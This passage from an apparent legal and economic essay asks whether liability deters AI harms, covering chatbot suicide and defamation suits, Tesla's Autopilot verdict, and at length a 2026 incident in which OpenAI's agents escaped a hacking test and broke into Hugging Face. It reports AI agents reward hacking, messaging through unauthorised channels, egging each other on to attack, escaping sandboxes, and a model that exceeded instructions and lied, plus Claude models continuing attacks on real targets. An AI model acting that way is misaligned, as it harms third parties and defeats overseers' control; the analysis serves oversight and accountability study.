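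In May 2025 a federal judge let most of the case proceed. The judge treated the chatbot as a product and, as National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) explains, was not prepared to hold that its output was speech protected by the First Amendment. A ruling for the company on that point might have ended such claims before any jury heard them. In January 2026, before trial, Character.AI and Google agreed to settle Garcia's case and several others, five in all according to RTTNews' *Character.ai Files For Chapter 11 Bankruptcy* (2026). They didn't publish the terms, so other developers cannot tell what such a death is likely to cost them.

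By then the company had already changed its service three times. In October 2024, it added a message that directed users to a suicide helpline when they mentioned harming themselves. It then introduced a separate model for teenagers, trained to avoid sensitive and suggestive replies. In November 2025, it stopped offering open-ended conversation to under-18s. In Shavell's terms, the company first took more care and then reduced its activity. One would expect this from a developer that cannot make a behaviour rare enough for a particular group of users, although the company may also have found that serving teenagers was no longer worth the trouble.

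Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, blaming "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds". The lawsuits were only part of the problem. Mint's *AI startup with 12 million users faces bankruptcy* cites court papers showing that the company was losing $8m to $9m a month because of the cost of computing power and staff. The company hopes to use the bankruptcy to settle all the remaining claims together. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* reports that these include suits by Kentucky, which alleges that its chatbots led children into self-harm, and Pennsylvania, which says that one of them posed as a licensed psychiatrist. The company put the assets its creditors will have to share at between $50m and $100m. If it finds no buyer, it will close the platform.

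The company is now close to judgment-proof, so damages no longer deter it much. Its victims have reason to seek a richer defendant, as Vitek's patients did. Google licensed Character.AI's technology in 2024 and rehired its founders. Google told A News (*Families sue AI firm after children's suicides*, 2025) that it had no part in designing or managing the chatbots, but it still joined the settlements. Large AI companies may decide to avoid small ones that serve vulnerable people, which would protect some users and leave others with less well-funded products.

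Adam Raine's family sued OpenAI in August 2025. OpenAI has since made changes of all three kinds. In September it announced restrictions around the model, under which ChatGPT would estimate users' ages, not discuss suicide with anyone under 18, and alert parents or the authorities where necessary. In October it said it had retrained the default model with advice from more than 170 clinicians, and that unsatisfactory replies in sensitive conversations had fallen by 65 to 80 per cent. In February 2026 it withdrew GPT-4o, the model Raine had used, from the ChatGPT app.

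The 65 to 80 per cent reduction in bad replies is OpenAI's own measurement. Nobody has measured whether fewer users now come to harm.

Not all customers wanted these changes. OpenAI first removed GPT-4o in August 2025, when it launched GPT-5, but restored it for paying subscribers within days because so many of them complained. When it removed the model for good, it said that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose it on a given day. The second withdrawal therefore cost OpenAI far less than the first would have, so the lawsuits do not fully explain why the company went through with it.

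The cases against OpenAI were still going on in autumn 2026. In February, a San Francisco court coordinated twelve of them. They allege, among other things, that ChatGPT was sycophantic by design and that OpenAI released it without adequate testing. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that in April a federal judge refused to dismiss a separate suit on behalf of a man who had killed his mother and himself. Lawyers at Tech Justice Law filed three more suits in October, one over the death of a 15-year-old (Tech Justice Law, 2026).

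In another October suit, the parents of Bowen Wan, an engineer with epilepsy, allege that GPT-4o drew up a 25-day plan for coming off the medication that controlled Wan's seizures. Wan died in February. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*, the parents rely on OpenAI's own rulebook for its models. The rulebook made refusing to reproduce copyrighted text a firm rule that no user could override, but gave less weight to its guidance on medical advice. The parents argue that OpenAI knew how to build the safeguard Wan needed.

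If the allegation is right, it fits the theory rather well, since publishers can afford to sue and most patients never do. Character.AI behaved similarly. It removed Disney's characters after a single letter from Disney's lawyers, but didn't bar children from open-ended chat until a year after Garcia sued. However, a firm rule against discussing medication would hurt users more than one against reciting copyrighted novels. Few people need a chatbot to recite a novel, but more than 300 million a week ask ChatGPT about health, and the medication rule would deprive many of them of good information.

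### False statements about people

In late 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT stopped with an error message whenever it was about to write certain names. One was Brian Hood, an Australian mayor who had threatened to sue OpenAI in 2023 because ChatGPT said he had gone to prison for bribery, when he had actually reported the bribery. Another was Jonathan Turley, an American law professor whom ChatGPT had falsely accused of sexual harassment. A third name, David Mayer, had no obvious connection to a complaint, and OpenAI said that one of its tools had flagged it by mistake.

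OpenAI had put a block around the model without changing the model's tendency to invent facts. The block was cheap and reliable but crude, because it also stopped ChatGPT from saying anything true about these people or anyone else with the same name, and from working on any document that mentioned them. It protected only those who had complained. A company would do this if it expected to pay for repeating a known falsehood, but not for a new falsehood about someone who had not yet noticed it.

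Courts have given developers little reason to expect greater liability. Mark Walters, an American radio host, sued OpenAI after ChatGPT generated a false claim, in response to a journalist, that he had been accused of embezzlement. In May 2025 a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI, partly because the company had warned users about errors and worked to reduce them. OpenAI has since tried to reduce fabricated answers, probably more because customers won't pay much for answers they have to check than because it fears defamation claims.

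### Driver assistance

*Benavides v. Tesla* ended in a large verdict. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on, when he bent down to find a dropped phone. The car ran through a junction and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injuring Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside it. Tesla blamed McGee, who had a foot on the accelerator. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had let drivers use Autopilot on roads it wasn't designed for, had not made sure they were paying attention, and had exaggerated what it could do.

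In August 2025 the jury put the victims' losses at $129m and held Tesla one third responsible. It ordered Tesla to pay about $43m for its share, plus $200m in punitive damages. Tesla had turned down an offer to settle for $60m. The trial judge upheld the verdict in February 2026.

The plaintiffs pointed to restrictions that Tesla could have placed on the use of its software, such as limiting it to suitable roads. They did not have to show that Tesla could have trained the software to see every parked car. As with the used-car dealer's agent, such restrictions could prevent harm that better training might not.

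Tesla settled several similar cases in the following months, which suggests the verdict changed its view of what a trial might cost. In January 2026 it stopped fitting Autopilot to new cars in the United States and Canada. Drivers who want the car to steer itself must now pay for the more advanced system, which Tesla calls Full Self-Driving (Supervised).

Two other explanations for this are at least as good as the $243m verdict, which was less than Tesla's average daily revenue in 2024. In December 2025, California's vehicle regulator had found that the name "Autopilot" misled buyers and threatened to suspend Tesla's licence to sell cars in the state. Tesla also earns a monthly fee from its more advanced system, so it had good reason to move customers onto it.

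A federal regulator had got Tesla to change the system well before the verdict. In December 2023, after the regulator's investigation, Tesla recalled about two million cars and updated their software to give inattentive drivers more warnings. Crashes continued, and a few months later the regulator opened a second inquiry into whether the update had worked.

### Why these cases do not prove deterrence

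To show that liability changed a company's behaviour, researchers need to know what the company would have done without it. Zabinski and Black could compare states that capped damages with states that did not. Researchers can't make that comparison for AI, because there are only a few large developers and each sells much the same model everywhere. Developers that haven't been sued are also a poor comparison group, because they know about the lawsuits too. Galasso and Luo found that device makers slowed down even when only their competitors were in court.

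The timing doesn't settle the matter either, because other pressures arrived with the lawsuits.

| What the company did | Type of change | Legal claims at the time | Other pressures at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT blocks certain names, by November 2024 | Block around the model | Threat of a defamation suit | Press coverage, European privacy law |
| OpenAI announces age estimation, September 2025 | Block around the model | Raine, filed three weeks earlier | Federal inquiry, Senate hearing |
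| Character.AI ends open-ended chat for under-18s, November 2025 | Service withdrawn from one group | Garcia and other families | Federal inquiry, new state law, bill in Congress |
| Tesla stops fitting Autopilot to new cars, January 2026 | Feature withdrawn | Benavides verdict and similar suits | Regulator's ruling, income from subscriptions |
| OpenAI removes GPT-4o from the ChatGPT app, February 2026 | Model withdrawn | About a dozen suits | Newer models, few remaining users |

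Events in September 2025 show how hard it is to separate the effects of lawsuits, government scrutiny and publicity. A News reports that within about a week, families filed new lawsuits against Character.AI, parents testified to the Senate about their children's deaths, and the Federal Trade Commission was investigating seven technology companies. OpenAI announced its age-estimation system on the day of the hearing. The company could have been responding to any of these events, or to newspaper coverage of them.

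These pressures are partly tied to liability, though. The Los Angeles Times says the lawsuits prompted California's politicians to pass new laws on chatbots, and the parents who testified were mostly parents who had sued. A lawsuit can change a company's behaviour by producing documents, publicity and legislation, even if the damages are too small to matter. If so, a rule that made cases settle quickly and in secret would lose some of that effect, even if victims received more money.

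In these cases, companies first did whatever they could do quickly, usually a block or a restriction on who could use the product. They retrained their models where they knew how, and withdrew a service when it had become unprofitable or had a replacement. None of the cases shows that the prospect of liability or penalties led a company to research a behaviour that nobody could suppress.

### A model that OpenAI did not release

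A company may also hold back a product before anyone is hurt. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it in late September because it misbehaved in tests. According to Reuters, Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model fell short of OpenAI's standards. No court had found OpenAI liable for anything the model did, and no regulator had ordered the company to stop.

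Expected liability may have contributed to OpenAI's decision. The company was already defending a dozen lawsuits that accused it of releasing GPT-4o too soon, and a record showing that it had knowingly released another faulty model would have helped any future plaintiff. But OpenAI might have made the same decision without tort law, because businesses don't want to buy an agent that exceeds its instructions and lies about it, and senators were preparing a hearing on rogue agents for the same week.

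The decision also cost OpenAI fairly little, because it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November and so lost weeks of sales rather than a whole generation of models. A developer that found a fault it had no prospect of fixing would have to choose between delaying indefinitely and releasing a model it expected to cause harm. No AI company has yet publicly faced that choice with a model this valuable, and the case for strict liability largely depends on how companies would make it.

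## The 2026 breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents

About two months before it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI discovered that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. Without being told to, agents running those models got out of the test environment and entered Hugging Face's systems to look for the test's answers. OpenAI has since published a detailed account of the causes, which makes it possible to ask what each liability rule would have done.

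### The test and the break-in

The test, ExploitGym, has 898 problems, and in each one an agent must exploit a software flaw. OpenAI wanted to measure the most its models could do, so it switched off the filters that normally stop customers from using them to hack. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the break-in to a research model that the company never planned to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, played a smaller part.

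The technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August traces the behaviour back to May.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 12–26 May | Left notes for one another on a shared service and reached the internet without permission | One team noticed some of this |
| 26–27 June | Took control of the shared service | On-call staff traced suspicious activity to the hacking test but advised that it need not stop |
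| 4–7 July | Overloaded the service until it failed | Rebuilt it, cut off their access and resumed testing |
| 8–13 July | Reached the internet again and broke into Hugging Face | Did not notice |
| 13–21 July | Attacked OpenAI's own research systems | Detected them on 19 July, told Hugging Face the next day and the public on 21 July |

The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes the company's finding that the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets that seemed to be connected with the test. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no tampering with public models. The company had to rebuild machines, replace passwords and keys, and bring in outside investigators, but its disclosure doesn't state the cost.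 The agents also used four accounts on other services, according to OpenAI (2026).

### What OpenAI could control

OpenAI blames the breach on four learned tendencies: reward hacking, persistence on tasks that seem impossible, communication through unauthorised channels, and a readiness to adopt other agents' goals. The test had 898 problems, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the break-in. Those 198 made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the problems the agents discussed with one another. Most of the agents had already obtained the right answer by cheating, but they thought the grader would also check how they had found it. The grader did not check this, so breaking into Hugging Face did not raise their scores.

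Training had strengthened some of these tendencies without OpenAI noticing. In one training task, an agent had to make a social media post show a particular time, but the page had no way to set one. The agent took control of the computer, changed the time and received a reward. OpenAI later searched its records and found that this kind of probing had become more common during a training run that helped produce the research model. The company corrects most of the cheats it finds, but it runs too many training tasks to be sure each has a legitimate solution.

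OpenAI had much more control over the test. It decided which shared services the agents could reach, gave some agents far more time to reason than any customer gets, and used problems that the test's creators had said might be impossible. It already used software to monitor models' written reasoning on many training runs and most internal coding work, but not on these tests. It also chose to resume testing on 7 July. At that time, the leaders dealing with the failed service did not know about the messages between agents that another team had seen in May.

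OpenAI had to remove the filters to measure how well the models could hack, since they would otherwise have refused. It had less excuse for omitting the other safeguards. In experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that the standing instructions and software surrounding ChatGPT could make the models over 100 times less likely to attack systems outside the test. Telling the agents to stay within bounds probably wouldn't have stopped them from working on the assigned problems. OpenAI could therefore have suppressed most of the conduct even though it had not trained the tendencies away.

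### A negligence claim

The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it* argues that what OpenAI owes depends on whether a machine escaped on its own or an engineer set up the test badly. In Lawfare, the law professor Kate Klonick points out that OpenAI's disclosure described neither negligence nor a misconfigured test. A court would not have to choose between escape and human error, because OpenAI could have monitored the agents or stopped the test even though they exploited a previously unknown flaw.

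The general kind of harm was probably foreseeable, so OpenAI's description of the incident as a rare and unexpected combination of events would be a weak defence. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments.

Causation is less certain. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. But it improved those monitors with hindsight, so the version available in July might have missed the activity. Even an alert might not have prevented the break-in, since the staff who received one on 27 June let the test continue. Hugging Face's best argument would therefore be that OpenAI should have paused the test that day until it understood what the agents were doing.

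Under Hand's test, whether OpenAI was careless depends on which losses the court counts. Suppose, with invented figures, that stopping would have cost OpenAI $1m in delays, and that carrying on meant a 10 per cent chance of a break-in that cost the victim $5m. The expected loss would be $0.5m, so carrying on would be reasonable. If there was also a one in 100,000 chance of a $1tn catastrophe, the expected loss would rise by $10m and carrying on would be careless. Even then, OpenAI would owe Hugging Face only the $5m it lost in the break-in.

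Hugging Face might not recover the full amount, because much of the known harm is the purely financial cost of investigating and cleaning up, though it could argue that the agents damaged the machines it had to rebuild. The question will probably stay open, because Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, isn't suing, according to TechSpot. He has instead asked OpenAI to release complete records of what the agents did and to contribute $100m of computing power for work on security tools.

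### Rules that do not depend on care

Strict liability would make the decision of 27 June irrelevant, but OpenAI would still pay only for a small loss. Porcaro, who teaches law at Duke University, wants the law to treat advanced AI as ultrahazardous, an older term for abnormally dangerous. Testing hacking agents without filters fits that description better than running a chatbot, because few companies do it and the people at risk have no part in it. But a claim would probably fail the American test for abnormally dangerous activities, since this break-in injured nobody and reasonable care might well have prevented it. The law professor Ryan Calo told Axios that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers if the courts see AI as socially useful.

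New legislation might not cover the case either. LaCasse reports in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* that Paul Ohm proposed strict liability for serious physical injuries and deaths connected with an AI cyber incident. For other losses, Ohm would let victims sue developers and deployers under the main hacking statute when an agent carries out an attack.

Treating the agents like employees would fit the facts better. The agents broke into Hugging Face while working on a task that OpenAI had set, and a person who did the same would probably have committed a deliberate wrong. OpenAI would then have been liable, including for purely financial losses, even if it had run all its monitors.

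Products liability would have had almost no effect. American law requires a sale, and there was none, because OpenAI never meant to sell the main model and the agents ran OpenAI's own copy of GPT-5.6 Sol, with reduced safeguards. The new European directive came too late to cover this incident, and Hugging Face could not have claimed under it anyway because it is a company.

### Near-miss damages and prosecution

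OpenAI describes the incident as a "warning shot", which is close to what Weil means by a near miss. On the invented figures, there would be 10,000 break-ins for every $1tn catastrophe, so the punitive damages for each would be $100m. (By coincidence, this is the value of the computing power that Delangue requested.)

On 27 June, OpenAI would then have faced a 10 per cent chance of paying $105m, an expected cost of $10.5m, so spending $1m to stop the test would have been an easy decision. With ordinary damages, the expected cost was only $0.5m, so continuing the test was cheaper. The larger award would also have given Hugging Face a much stronger reason to sue.

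A jury might not accept that a catastrophe was even that likely, because the agents were trying to get test answers, and some refused to take part or tried to stop the others from copying private data. But one agent that had doubts about attacking Hugging Face dropped them when another agent posted the word "GO". Agents this easily persuaded could do far more damage if they were pursuing a worse goal.

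Schneier on Security asks why nobody has charged OpenAI, and compares the incident with the Morris worm, which was also an experiment that escaped. The obstacle is proving intent, because an agent's written doubts about whether it had permission don't show that anyone at OpenAI knew about the intrusion. Under the Hawley–Murphy bill, the case would instead depend on whether OpenAI's safeguards were reasonable. Regulators may also act under existing law, since Axios reports that more than a dozen state attorneys general have asked OpenAI to preserve documents about the incident.

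### The incidents at Anthropic and Meta

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations, beginning in April. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding with an outside testing company, Irregular, had left them online.

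The three models behaved differently. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was real and kept going, eventually reaching a database with several hundred rows of a company's data. Claude Mythos 5 considered whether it was on the real internet but persuaded itself that it wasn't. It then published harmful software that ran on 15 outside computers. A newer research model stopped once it concluded that its target was real. Anthropic warns against drawing strong conclusions from three uncontrolled cases.

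Meta disclosed a similar incident on 5 August. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) attributes it to a configuration error, and Fortune (2026) reports that Irregular was again the testing company.

Negligence would be easier to prove in these cases than in OpenAI's. Somebody should have checked that the internet connection was closed, and courts usually treat a missed routine check as careless. A court might still have to divide the blame between the developer and Irregular. Anthropic considers its incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the model's training. That fairly describes how the models got out, but it doesn't fully explain why Opus 4.7 carried on.

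The two organisations Anthropic was able to contact had not noticed the intrusions. Without the review, they would probably never have claimed compensation under any liability rule. Strict liability would have given Anthropic a financial reason not to conduct the review.

### What OpenAI changed, and what liability could have added

OpenAI has moved risky work into more isolated environments with fewer routes to the internet, and is using its own models to search for weaknesses. It now monitors the reasoning of models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol whenever they use tools in reinforcement learning or testing. Staff receive the most severe alarms at any hour and are expected to pause the activity if they can't rule out a real problem within 30 minutes. In training, OpenAI is expanding the use of rewards for reporting a broken task or stopping safely, and is teaching agents to distrust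 unauthorised instructions. It also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned run was still on hold in late August.

The results so far are mixed. GPT-6 Astra did well on the test that OpenAI built after the breach, but on 20 September a model reached the internet during a training run, and the run continued for more than two hours after the alarm. That is longer than the 30-minute rule seems to allow, though OpenAI may not have classed the alarm among the most severe.

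OpenAI describes the cost and delay of its response as significant, and they probably exceed anything Hugging Face could have won in court. If the risk of such disruption did not lead OpenAI to monitor the tests beforehand, a small claim for damages would hardly have done so. The on-call staff also seem to have lacked information more than motive. Larger penalties might have had an effect earlier, by giving managers a reason to extend the monitoring and decide who could stop a test. An insurer could also have required both of these measures.

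Negligence law may deter other developers more after the incident than before, because they can no longer easily claim that they didn't foresee such a break-in. Calo expects it to push companies towards stronger testing and controls, as it has in computer security. Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, proposed a more direct remedy at the Senate hearing. According to LaCasse, Hobbhahn wants independent researchers to have the same access as employees throughout a model's development. A researcher with that access might have connected the messages in May with the alarm in June.

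Heavier liability might also have led OpenAI to disclose less. When Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July, it didn't know whose model was responsible, and OpenAI came forward five days later. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) argues that the episode shows a need for better rules on sharing such information. OpenAI's August report contains much of the evidence a plaintiff would need. But Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI asked its outside reviewers, METR and Redwood Research, to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. The warnings in May and June, which matter most to a negligence claim, fell outside that period.
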